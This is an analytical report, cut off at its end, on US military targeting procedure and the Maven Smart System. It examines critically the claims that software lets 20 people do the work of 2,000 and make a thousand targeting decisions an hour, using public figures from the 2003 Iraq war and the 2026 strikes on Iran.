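# Smaller military targeting cells and the changing work of human targeteers

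## How military targets are chosen and who does the work

Targeting is deciding what an armed force will attack, in what order and with which weapons, and then judging whether the attack achieved its purpose. Most of this is desk work, done in one or more headquarters. Before an aircraft takes off, staff study the site, collect the evidence into a file, measure the exact point to hit, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and put the target on a list for a commander to approve. Large air campaigns have needed large staffs. Since 2020 the United States has moved a growing share of the work into software, chiefly the Maven Smart System. One army corps has reportedly used about 20 people to match a 2003 targeting operation that drew on more than 2,000.

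Whether a smaller staff still catches mistakes depends on where the older process had its checks and who carried them out. The American process is fairly easy to follow because the Pentagon publishes much of its targeting procedure.

### Targets and the people who work on them

The main US targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the enemy and that somebody is considering for attack or other action. Other action includes jamming, cyberattacks and even talks with local leaders. A target can be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something intangible. NATO's *AJP-3.9* has a broader definition, and the United States has formally reserved the right to keep using its own. Under the American definition, something can be a target for months before anyone approves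 a strike on it, and some targets are never struck.

A targeteer has formal training and guides this process by finding, documenting, checking and proposing targets and helping to match them with weapons. A weaponeer is trained separately to work out which weapon, and how many of them, will produce a given effect. Both usually work in or for a targeting cell, the group in a headquarters that turns intelligence into approved targets. The cell has always shared the work with others. Under what the Joint Chiefs call federated support, the Defense Intelligence Agency researches targets, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supplies imagery analysis, and the Joint Warfare Analysis Center models enemy networks, all from a distance. Any head count therefore depends on who is counted as part of the cell.

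Targeteers also classify targets by timing. Staff study and list a deliberate target before an operation, and it is usually something fixed, such as a bridge or a bunker. A dynamic target turns up, or changes, too late for the planned cycle, so staff handle it as it appears, typically within the current 24 hours. Staff may plan an attack on a mobile missile launcher weeks ahead and still have to treat it as dynamic on the day, because they learn its location only then. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour in both cases but accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they strike it.

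### The six phases of the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps from setting a commander's aims to assessing the results. The US version has six phases, which can overlap and run in parallel. An enemy air defence network, one of the US manual's examples, shows how the phases fit together.

The cycle starts with the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services' forces in an operation. Strategists, planners and intelligence analysts draft objectives, such as letting friendly aircraft fly safely over one province. The commander approves the objectives and issues guidance on which kinds of target come first, what counts as adequate identification, and who else may approve targets.

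Target development, the second phase, is mainly the work of intelligence staff and targeteers. They break the network into components (early-warning radars, missile sites, airfields, communications) and ask which ones the enemy needs most, how quickly the enemy could repair them, and whether something else could do their job. If they choose a radar site, someone opens an electronic target folder for it, which holds imagery, a description of what the site does, planning data and legal information. Imagery analysts study and annotate the pictures. A certified analyst measures the latitude, longitude and elevation of the aimpoint, the spot a weapon should hit. Staff add to the folder through basic, intermediate and advanced stages until it holds enough to support an attack operationally and legally.

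Two checks follow. In vetting, intelligence agencies assess whether the information about the target is accurate. In validation, a board confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when forces may fire. Vetting is optional, so a board can, in principle, validate a target using intelligence that no outside agency has checked. A commander requests vetting where there is a high risk of mischaracterising the target, or where civilians may also use the site. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and take attention away from the riskiest cases. The agencies' assessment does not bind the commander.

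Validated targets go onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if a condition applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions or a duty to consult another agency first. The air, land and naval commands nominate targets from these lists to be struck in a coming period, and staff merge the nominations into one ranked list. The draft list can contain more targets than the available aircraft and missiles can strike, so planners draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out.

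A separate no-strike list covers places and things protected by the law of war or the rules of engagement, such as hospitals, schools, religious and cultural sites, and the embassies of countries outside the war. Intelligence staff maintain the list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) contains procedures for approving it, distributing it and changing an entry's status. A school in which enemy troops have taken up position becomes a lawful objective if attacking it offers a definite military advantage, and it may stop being one when they leave. Target lists and no-strike lists therefore both go out of date, and an old entry can show a protected site as a target or a lawful target as protected.

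In the third phase, weaponeers look for the radar's weak points, pair them with available weapons and calculate how many weapons would be needed. Their models use the target's size, shape and hardness, along with the altitude, range and angle of the attack, to calculate the probability of damage for each pairing. Certified staff also estimate each pairing's collateral damage, which is the expected harm to civilians and civilian property. This estimate depends on the weapon, so using a smaller bomb can change it.

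If the expected harm exceeds the theatre's threshold, the decision passes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also rule out deciding by casualty figures alone. The figures inform a legal judgement of proportionality, which requires that the civilian harm commanders expect not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Military lawyers advise on that judgement, review the choice of targets and forces for compliance with the law, and should be available at every level of command. Civil affairs officers advise on civilians and protected sites. None of this helps much if the building is not a radar station, because the damage estimate depends on identifying the target correctly.

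The commander's decision comes fourth. Planners match the targets with actual aircraft, crews and munitions and brief the commander, who can approve the draft list, reject it or approve it with changes. Commanders can also delegate this power. The folders are too long for the meeting, so targeteers condense each one into a short brief. The commander normally hears a summary of the plan, and the approving officer has to take on trust anything it leaves out.

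In the fifth phase, units plan and carry out the missions. People are supposed to check again that the target still matters, that its location is right and that someone has positively identified it. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful. Dynamic targets also enter the process in this phase. Staff take them through six quick steps, which the military calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The fourth step alone includes validation, the check against the no-strike list, the choice of weapon, the collateral damage estimate and the approval. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can sometimes complete almost the whole sequence alone, with much less coordination.

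Assessment is the last phase. Analysts estimate the physical damage and the harm to civilians, judge whether a target such as a radar still works and how the weapons performed, and recommend whether to strike again.

Targeting used computers well before the present wave of AI. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged commanders to automate the steps of the targeting cycle where possible. They noted that many parts of the cycle ran on software but that no single tool covered the whole process, and they warned targeteers not to rely on automation for expertise. For example, someone might use an automatic weather feed without knowing its weaknesses or whether a forecaster had looked at the data, and then make a risky decision based on expired information.

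### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

When aircraft do the striking, the phases run to a timetable. The headquarters that runs the air war issues an air tasking order for each 24-hour period, a directive that assigns every mission its aircraft, target, times, call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling. Preparing one takes 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, go through the fixed points:

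| Hours before the flying day begins | What happens |
|---|---|
| 72 | The commander's guidance starts the cycle |
| 60 | Staff issue the air operations directive, which sets the day's priorities |
| 36 | Staff settle the ranked target list |
| 24 | Planners finish the master air attack plan, which matches targets with weapons and aircraft |
| 12 | Staff issue the air tasking order |
| 0 | Aircraft begin 24 hours of missions |

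A new order takes effect every day, so staff are always working on several at once. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and a 2024 Air Force manual has the same deadlines.

The cycle is long because it routinely handles hundreds of targets. Each needs a suitable weapon, an aircraft that can carry it through the enemy's defences, a crew, perhaps escorts and jamming aircraft, and tankers to refuel them all. Often the best match is not available for every target, and planners have to repeat the matching. This also makes late changes difficult. To add a mission after the list closes at 36 hours, planners must take aircraft from another mission, which disrupts the tankers and escorts for that one, and the disruption spreads through the plan.

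Dynamic targeting can bypass the timetable, but only for a few targets, because commanders hold back just a few aircraft for it. If a general decides that several dozen known targets have become urgent, there are too many to treat as dynamic, and it is too late to swap them into the next day's order. One of the two authors reports seeing this repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

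Clerical work takes up much of the 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that staff have in recent years done most of the coordination behind the target list in Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides. At practically every command they visited or spoke with, somebody joked that Microsoft Office was the main weapon system in targeting. The files take a long time to make and fall out of sync, both between slides and spreadsheets and between commands. Classification rules and poor communications often prevent staff from solving this with a shared drive, so they edit separate copies and reconcile them later. At other points in the process, staff retype data from one system into another.

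If new information leads staff to move a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner using yesterday's spreadsheet will still see it listed as a target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say version errors like this can kill civilians or friendly troops, though they cite no particular strike in which this happened. The older process was therefore not necessarily careful just because it used many people. Some of them were checking judgements, and some were copying spreadsheet cells from one file to another and making mistakes.

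### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main targeting software. It is a decision-support system, which gathers data and proposes options while a person formally decides. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced Google and built most of the present system.

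Much of what is publicly known about how Maven Smart System works appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The analysis draws on official video demonstrations, interviews, press reports, a recent book and unpublished Palantir documents. A good deal of this material comes from people who built, bought or sell the system, and demonstrations show the software under favorable conditions.

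The work begins with a map. Drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports all feed into it, alongside the positions of friendly forces. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had connected 179 separate data sources by 2024. Before this, an analyst might have had to consult several unconnected systems, sometimes by collecting printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that people used to spend about 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. (This looks like an impression and not a measurement, but it fits the spreadsheet stories.)

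Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, then search the pictures and video. When a model finds something that resembles a vehicle of interest, for example, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Analysts are still responsible for reviewing and confirming these labels, a step CSIS describes as quick and straightforward.

The user can turn a detection into a proposed target without leaving the screen. An algorithm suggests and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The request then goes for approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a digital workflow that runs from intelligence analysts to the officers who choose targets, then to the firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage. Each user's role and security clearance determine what they can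 see. Once someone has approved an artillery strike, the software sends the target data and the order to the artillery's own control system, so nobody has to retype them. More recently, Palantir has added language models that let users ask the system questions in ordinary English and search large sets of documents.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this sequence used to take "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. All the steps of the targeting cycle remain, but most of the manual transfer between them is gone. So are the occasions when a second or third person handled the same target and might have noticed something odd, though it is unclear whether they did. CSIS conclude that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but they give no error rates from before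 or after the change.

The software has spread fast, with more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS infers that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's statement that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that the software become a formal programme with its own place in the budget. The air tasking cycle has been slower to change. The Air Force has several newer planning tools, but as of July 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had found none that appeared to manage the whole cycle.

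The army worked out how to use Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps, which the United States keeps ready to deploy at very short notice, and in the corps's exercise series, Scarlet Dragon. In these exercises soldiers practise finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, filtering out those they may not lawfully attack, ranking the rest, assigning them to units and firing. They start with simple simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets. Software developers work alongside them and revise the system in 90-day cycles. The corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the system was central to its targeting. Joe O'Callaghan, the corps's former chief of fires, led much of this work, and War Room, the Army War College's online journal, credits him as a key architect of the system. The other services have since joined the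 exercises, and NATO members took part in 2023. The comparison with the 2003 staff comes from this corps and its exercises.

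## The claim that 20 people matched a staff of 2,000

The comparison comes from two sentences in Probasco's August 2024 study of how the army developed Maven. Probasco wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps, using the software, had shown it could "match the performance" of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. (Time-critical targets, which the Air Force calls time-sensitive, are so important or so fleeting that commanders want them struck at once.) The corps did this with "roughly 20 people" in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

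Probasco gave no source for either number and did not define performance. The study was mainly about the leadership, contracts and company partnerships behind Maven, and it left out most details of how units use the system, which is still in operation. The evidence came largely from interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, some of whom had helped build the software. The researchers also watched one development exercise, in June 2023. The corps gave them data from Maven under a formal agreement, so somebody may well have measured performance carefully, but no measurement is public.

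The wording became stronger as other people repeated it. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, published the same month, reported that 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload" as the 2003 staff. In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that 20 people in 2022 had accomplished targeting work that "had required 2,000 personnel" in 2003. Elsewhere in the same study, they describe the change as a cut in the staff needed for the whole targeting cycle. They cite only the 2024 study for the numbers.

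These are different claims, because a cell can benefit from 2,000 people without needing all of them, and a team can match another team's speed without doing the same amount of work. The 2024 comparison was also with a cell that handled urgent targets outside the daily plan, whereas the 2026 study describes a success in deliberate targeting. If the corps achieved the result in 2022, it did so before the study's interviews began, and the study's account of it probably came from the corps.

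A second figure comes from O'Callaghan, the corps's former chief of fires. According to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, written during the 2026 war with Iran, he said on a podcast that a classified study had found that military staff using Palantir's system could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with one-tenth of the people. He added that the figure would have improved since. The Economist names neither the podcast nor the study.

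A tenth of 2,000 is 200, which is ten times the size of the corps's cell. The two figures could both be right, because planning an entire war is a bigger job than handling urgent targets during one. But anyone who wants a general figure for how much Maven reduces staffing has to choose between 90 and 99 per cent, and the studies behind both are unavailable.

### Who the 2,000 were

The American-led air component reported its own staff numbers in the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary dated 30 April. The Combined Air Operations Center, the headquarters in Saudi Arabia that ran the air war, had 672 people before the invasion and 1,966 on 21 March, just after it began. About 43 per cent of them had formal training in the work of such a centre. Probasco probably meant this staff, although 1,966 is slightly under 2,000, not over it.

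If so, the 2,000 were the staff of the whole air war. The centre planned and controlled every coalition air mission. In a wartime news story, the U.S. Air Force described this work as everything from picking targets and choosing munitions to getting past Iraqi air defences and coordinating the routes of hundreds of aircraft. In the 30 days the summary covers, coalition aircraft flew 41,404 sorties. Staff at the centre managed an estimated 1,200 airspace control measures a day (the corridors, altitudes and closed areas that keep aircraft, missiles and shells apart). Tankers had to be in the right place to deliver more than 400 million pounds of fuel, and the people who scheduled them are presumably among the 1,966.

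The cell that dealt with time-sensitive targets was much smaller. Orban described it as a "25-person team" in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article from the war. The article does not make clear whether 25 was the total or the number on each shift. Either way, the cell that the corps set out to match was about the same size as the corps's own.

Its workload is on record too. The U.S. Air Force counted 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, which it defined narrowly as enemy leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Of these, 102 were against weapons of mass destruction, 50 against leaders and 4 against terrorists. Aircraft already in the air also flew 686 missions against other mobile or important targets, listed as dynamic in the summary. Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003) reported the same two totals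 that May. Together they make 842 missions across all of Iraq in 720 hours, which is about 28 a day, or just over one an hour.

Most of the air war was outside the small cell's work. Air Force Magazine (2003) reported about 20,000 individual strikes in total, with about 78 per cent of the air component's effort going to support ground forces. The comparison therefore seems to use the output of a small cell but the head count of the headquarters around it.

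There is a case for counting the headquarters, because the cell could not have worked alone. Orban reports that its members checked with other planners in the centre before any attack. They often diverted aircraft that those planners had armed, scheduled and refuelled for another purpose. In one case a B-1 bomber on its way home from a planned mission struck a leadership target and then went to help soldiers under attack. A much larger staff had got the bomber into the air, though the cell's 25 people deserve credit for diverting it. It is therefore fair to say that the cell "benefitted from" that staff. But the corps's 20 people also depended on others, whom the comparison does not count.

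### How the ratio moves with the boundary

Lieutenant Colonel Gary Backes, who worked in the 2003 cell, showed Orban how he would handle a mobile radar truck on the southern edge of Baghdad. From his desk he could call up maps and satellite photographs of the truck, lists of the strike and surveillance aircraft then flying, and an inventory of available weapons. One way to compare the two cells is to count the people that Backes and a soldier using Maven in the corps's cell would each need to handle such a truck.

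| People counted in 2003 | People counted in the corps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Whole air operations centre: 1,966 | One cell: 20 | 98 to 1 |
| Whole air operations centre: 1,966 | Two shifts of 20: 40 | 49 to 1 |
| Whole air operations centre: 1,966 | Two shifts, plus 160 people elsewhere: 200 | 10 to 1 |
| Time-sensitive targeting cell: 25 | One cell: 20 | 1.25 to 1 |

The first row is roughly the published comparison. The second assumes that the corps's 20 people were a single shift. War goes on day and night, so the cell would need at least one more shift, whereas the 1,966 presumably includes everyone at the centre. The third row adds an invented figure of 160 people elsewhere to show how few outsiders it takes to reduce a hundredfold saving to a tenfold one. The last row compares cell with cell, which removes nearly all of the saving.

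That last row understates the software's effect. The 2003 cell got its imagery, its aircraft and part of its checking from the rest of the centre, while Maven supplies some of that directly to the corps's cell. A fair ratio would count the people doing the same tasks on both sides, wherever they sat, but nobody has published one.

### The people outside the 20

Some of the people missing from the count do intelligence work. The satellite images on a Maven screen come from agencies with their own staffs, one of which, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, was running the Maven programme by 2024. For the strikes on Iran, The Economist describes an intelligence directorate at US Central Command that maintains a database of thousands of possible targets, along with the no-strike lists. Weaponeers, lawyers, planners and operations staff then work on the targets in turn. All these people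 still had jobs to do while Maven was in use. Algorithms also need clean data, which War Room highlights as "data governance" in presenting its interview with O'Callaghan.

Probasco confirmed from contract records and interviews that at least 21 software companies had also taken part between 2018 and 2023, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. One contractor, ECS Federal, recruited the others and managed their contracts. Another, MORSE Corporation, tested the software continuously. At the exercise in June 2023, the researchers saw several company engineers working beside soldiers and marines, teaching them the system and noting what annoyed them. Palantir's engineers also supported the corps at its base in North Carolina and on several deployments abroad.

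Besides training people, developers worked with soldiers to improve a detection algorithm after the soldiers noticed that changing weather had made it less accurate. On other occasions, users switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. The head count of a 20-person cell leaves out the engineers it can call on. Contract values also understate this labour, because some companies worked before they had a contract and some took part at a loss.

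Not all of these people should be added to the 20. A programmer may write a feature once that serves 20,000 users for years, so that labour should be spread across everyone who uses it. Engineers who travel with a unit and analysts who confirm detections every day are closer to ordinary staff, such as an officer who has to copy target data from one system to another each night. A sensible count would include the hours these engineers and analysts spend on that unit's targets.

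The 2003 figure also excludes outside labour. The cell in Saudi Arabia had its own specialised software, which the military had tested in experiments and exercises the year before. It received requests by telephone from the United States. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File*, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who commanded the air component, said his people had rehearsed the hunt for Iraq's Scud missiles three or four times at Nellis, an air base in Nevada. Nobody has added up the outside labour for either case, and it is not obvious which total would be larger.

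### What "match the performance" could have measured

Speed is the most likely candidate, because it is what the corps talks about. Brigadier General John Cogbill, its deputy commander, told a conference in 2024 that passing a target digitally took 743 minutes in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise and now took less than one. In that first trial, according to Army Times, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank in the open at the corps's base, and the system sent the tank's data to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank.

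This is a real improvement, but it is a measure of how fast data travel from one place to another. Working out whether the tank is a tank is a separate task. The 743 minutes also come from the corps's own first attempt in 2020, so they give no indication of how fast the 2003 cell was. That cell could be very fast. Its operations director, Major Alex Koven, told Orban that it had sometimes got support to special forces teams within two or three minutes. (He was choosing his best cases, no doubt, and support for troops in contact is easier to justify than a strike on a suspected leader's house.)

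The corps could also have matched the 2003 cell on volume. Matching its roughly 28 missions a day would not be very hard in an exercise, where the organisers decide how many targets appear. The thousand decisions an hour that the corps hopes to make can't be compared with the 2003 mission count, because they include decisions to dismiss a target, which the mission count would not include.

Targeting quality matters most for civilians, but it has no public baseline. Government Executive noted that the Air Force's summary did not assess the accuracy of any of the bombs. The summary also omits how many targets the cell wrongly identified and how many proposals it turned down. The corps therefore could not have used the summary to show that it matched the 2003 cell on judgement, though it may have used classified records.

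The weapons also differ. Most of the corps's published work with Maven concerns artillery and missiles, while the 2003 centre mainly sent aircraft. *Army Tactical Missile System and Fixed-Wing*, an army thesis on time-sensitive targets, assesses the two kinds of weapon separately at every step from finding a target to judging the damage, because their range, responsiveness and risks differ. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the air tasking cycle significantly more complex than the army's process. They propose a tool to do much of the air planning but acknowledge that it does not yet exist.

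The best reason to doubt that the corps's 20 people replaced the staff of 2,000 is that their software did not do air tasking, which was a large part of that staff's work in 2003. In 2026, two researchers who think highly of Maven were still recommending that somebody build software to do it.

An exercise also demands less of a targeting staff than a war does, because the corps fires at practice targets with no civilians living nearby. In 2003 Iraqi crews parked missile trucks between houses on residential streets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the targeting team had to estimate the harm to civilians around the clock. A member of the team said in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) that reports on the riskiest cases went up the chain of command. These consultations take staff time. The corps had also run at least ten rounds of its exercise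 by August 2024, so some of the improvement may come from practice, which would have made the soldiers faster with any tool.

In an exercise, unlike in a war, the organisers know what every target really is, so they could record how often a cell of 20 approved a decoy or rejected a genuine launcher. If the corps kept such records, they would be more informative than the ratio.

### Other reported reductions

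Officers elsewhere describe similar savings, usually without giving their names. A former NATO general involved with Maven told The Economist that work that once took dozens of people tens of hours could be reduced to two minutes. A European general said that his side was moving from ten targets a day to 300 and hoped to reach 3,000. With no cut in staff, the increase to 300 would reduce the labour per target by about 97 per cent. The generals were describing time and output, and neither said how many posts his headquarters had cut.

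Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that several headquarters under three- and four-star generals now brief their commanders directly from Maven's screens, which saves the hours that staff used to spend on slides. They expect further savings if software takes over parts of the air tasking cycle. They also warn that leaders who see how quickly the software moves information may underestimate how many people are needed for the remaining judgements, a risk that applies to their own comparison.

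The clearest reported cut in posts was a political choice and had little to do with software. An American official told The Economist that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced the number of Pentagon staff working on the protection of civilians by 90 per cent. Central Command's civilian harm team, which advises on civilians and protected sites near a target, had shrunk to a third of its earlier size, with the heaviest losses among those who worked on planning and in the cells that direct strikes. These cuts are relevant because a targeting staff can shrink when a headquarters stops doing some of the work as well as when software speeds it up, and a head count alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

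### What data would settle the claim

The quickest step would be to release existing material. The corps has data from Maven, some of which it shared with Probasco's team, and O'Callaghan's classified study presumably contains a method and a baseline. Even a redacted version could show which tasks the study included, whether its one-tenth figure includes intelligence analysts and contractors, and what quality of plan counted as equal.

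A direct test would cost more but answer the question better. The army could give the same scenario to several trained cells, some large and some small, some with Maven and some with the older tools, and plant false targets among the real ones. The organisers would log the hours of everyone who contributed, including the analysts and engineers outside the room, and count both the false targets accepted and the real ones missed. Giving the older tools to small cells as well as large ones would show how many of the 2,000 were unnecessary even without new software.

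The war with Iran could be compared with the 2003 war. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, with Maven in use. The 2003 summary lists about 19,900 aimpoints struck in 30 days. One target can have several aimpoints, so the two counts would first have to be converted to the same unit. The comparison also needs staff figures that are missing for the Iran war, showing how many people worked on those targets in Central Command's headquarters in Florida, at the air operations centre, in the intelligence agencies and at the contractors, and what each group did. In 2003 the air component published its head count 12 days after the end of the period it covered.

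## What a thousand targeting decisions an hour would mean

In the study that compared the corps's cell with the staff of 2003, Probasco also writes that army leaders hope Maven will let firing units make "one thousand high-quality decisions" on the battlefield in one hour. Choosing a target and dismissing one both count as decisions, so a unit that considered 1,000 possible targets in an hour, dismissed 990 and attacked ten would meet the aim.

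Probasco does not define "high-quality". "Firing units" is plural, so the thousand decisions could come from one cell or from ten. It is also unclear whether the units would keep up this pace or reach it only in short bursts. If they kept it up, they would decide on as many targets in 13 hours as US forces struck in 38 days of war with Iran.

Press accounts changed the aim as they repeated it. Army Times described it as helping a commander process "1,000 tactical decisions an hour", which is close to the original, but its headline was about small teams that could "probe 1,000 targets per hour". After the war with Iran had begun, *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, an article on the military news site Sandboxx, credited the software with the ability to "nominate up to 1,000 targets for strikes per hour". That version presents a hope as an existing capability,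 has the software making proposals where people were going to make decisions, and leaves out the targets that people would dismiss.

### Detections, nominations, decisions and strikes

A figure for Maven's speed can refer to the rate of detections, nominations, targeting decisions or strikes. A detection is a mark that software puts on an image where something looks like a target, such as a missile launcher. A nomination is a proposal to attack it, a targeting decision accepts or dismisses that proposal, and a strike is the attack itself. There are normally fewer of these at each stage than at the one before, so mistaking a detection rate for a strike rate greatly overstates the amount of bombing, and mistaking a strike rate for a decision rate understates the reviewers' work.

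Detections are the easiest to produce in bulk. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Software can search at that scale, but someone then has to deal with what it finds. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early deployment in Somalia. People reviewing the output of a detector that inaccurate should be dismissing most of its detections.

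There are wartime figures for nominations. In 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukraine as "points of interest", a term meant to avoid suggesting that the United States was itself fighting. According to Kraus, the corps passed on 70 on some days and 267 on its record day. That record averages about 11 an hour, and the Ukrainians still had to decide whether to fire. The same corps's aim of a thousand an hour is about 90 times higher.

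### Estimates of how many decisions Maven allows

The most direct estimate of a decision rate, 30 an hour without Maven and 80 with it, comes from an officer quoted in Manson's 2024 reporting for Bloomberg. This is one person's impression, and no public record shows how many of the 80 decisions were right.

Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), a podcast about the same reporting, describes a demonstration that Manson watched at the corps's base. Besides the yellow boxes, the screen showed blue ones around things not to hit, such as schools, hospitals and friendly forces. A reviewer who sees a blue box doesn't need to look the building up in a separate list, which saves time and is safe as long as somebody has kept the list behind the boxes up to date.

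In Manson's 2026 book, an unnamed official makes a larger claim, that daily capacity rose from under 100 targets to 1,000 with computer vision, and then to as many as 5,000 with language models. Accounts of the book disagree about what the official was counting. GZERO Media (2026) says the system could "process" 1,000 and then 5,000 targets a day, whereas AI Chief's *Military's AI Long Before Claude's Boom* describes the same numbers as targets the United States could strike. CSIS, citing an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, describes the two steps as tenfold and fivefold gains in targeting speed.

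The starting figure of under 100 targets a day is hard to believe if it refers to strikes. In 2003, long before Maven existed, the coalition struck roughly 660 aimpoints a day. That would be fewer than 100 targets only if the average target had about seven aimpoints, and CSIS's *$3.7 Billion*, an estimate of the early costs of the Iran war, puts the 2003 figure at only about 1.5 munitions per target. CSIS's analysis of Maven nevertheless describes the first day's strikes on Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the software. "Under 100 a day" makes more sense as the number of targets that one headquarters could find and prepare. Either way, 5,000 a day is 208 an hour, about a fifth of the army's aim.

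### The pace of the strikes on Iran

The campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first day's count in a briefing, which the Department of War reported in *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026). CSIS's cost estimate includes the total for the first hundred hours from Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command (CENTCOM). Later totals come from the 28 March edition of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), a 1 April release covered in Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026), and CENTCOM's 6 April fact sheet.

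| Period from the start of the campaign | Targets US forces struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | 480 |
| To 28 March | More than 11,000 | 380 |
| To 1 April (the one-month total) | More than 12,300 | 370 |
| To 6 April | More than 13,000 | 340 |

The first day was exceptional. Over the next three days the pace fell to about 320 targets a day. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that it picked up again between the seventh and tenth days and then settled at 300 to 500. (These are American figures only. Israel struck more than 750 further targets on the first day, and by the fourteenth day the two countries together had struck over 15,000, more than half of them Israeli.)

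CSIS attributes the slowdown to several causes, most of them unrelated to the speed of decision-making. Long-range missiles such as the Tomahawk were scarce and cost around $3.5 million each, so Central Command was probably rationing them. Once Iran's air defences had weakened, aircraft could fly closer and drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000. But aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The original target list was also running out, and new targets take time to identify, validate and turn into an attack plan.

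The missile shortage was serious. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that US forces had fired more Tomahawks in a month than in any previous campaign, citing a CSIS count of 850, compared with 288 in the 42 days of the 1991 Gulf War. *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, argues that the decisive factor in such a war is now the industrial capacity to sustain both strikes and defence against enemy attacks.

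These limits rule out a thousand strikes an hour. According to Cooper's figures in CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* (2026), US forces had fired 13,629 strike munitions at more than 13,000 targets by the ceasefire. At a thousand targets an hour, they would have used all those munitions in about 13 hours. Central Command's 11,000 combat flights by 28 March come to about 16 an hour, and its list of aircraft includes tankers and surveillance planes that drop no bombs. A headquarters that made a thousand decisions an hour for long would have to reject nearly all the targets or build up a backlog of targets that its forces could not strike for weeks.

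Central Command was probably counting something close to individual aimpoints as targets. Cooper's figures work out to slightly more than one munition per target, which is very low if a target can be a whole air base with dozens of buildings. If Central Command was counting aimpoints, one target folder may cover many of the 13,000 targets, and the staff had fewer separate cases to research. But two buildings in one compound can have quite different uses, so each still has to be checked.

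It is uncertain how much Maven accounts for the pace. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in May that the operation had "leveraged" the software to conduct its strikes. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026) that classified use of Maven had risen 89 per cent in a month, and that its users had at one point gone through about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) in a day. These figures show heavy use, but a token count cannot be converted into a number of targeting decisions. The Pentagon gave no specific examples from the war. When Pigman reported on Maven in April in *AI at war* (2026), the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance, and Pigman treated its central role as an assumption.

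Nobody has published the number of proposed targets that American staff dismissed. The strike counts therefore measure only part of the reviewers' work.

### How long each decision could take

At a thousand decisions an hour, one falls due every 3.6 seconds. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay in an online newsletter, divides the work among the corps's 20 people and gets one decision every 72 seconds for each of them. The same sum can be turned round to give the staff needed for a check of a given length:

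**people on duty = targets per hour × hours of checking per target**

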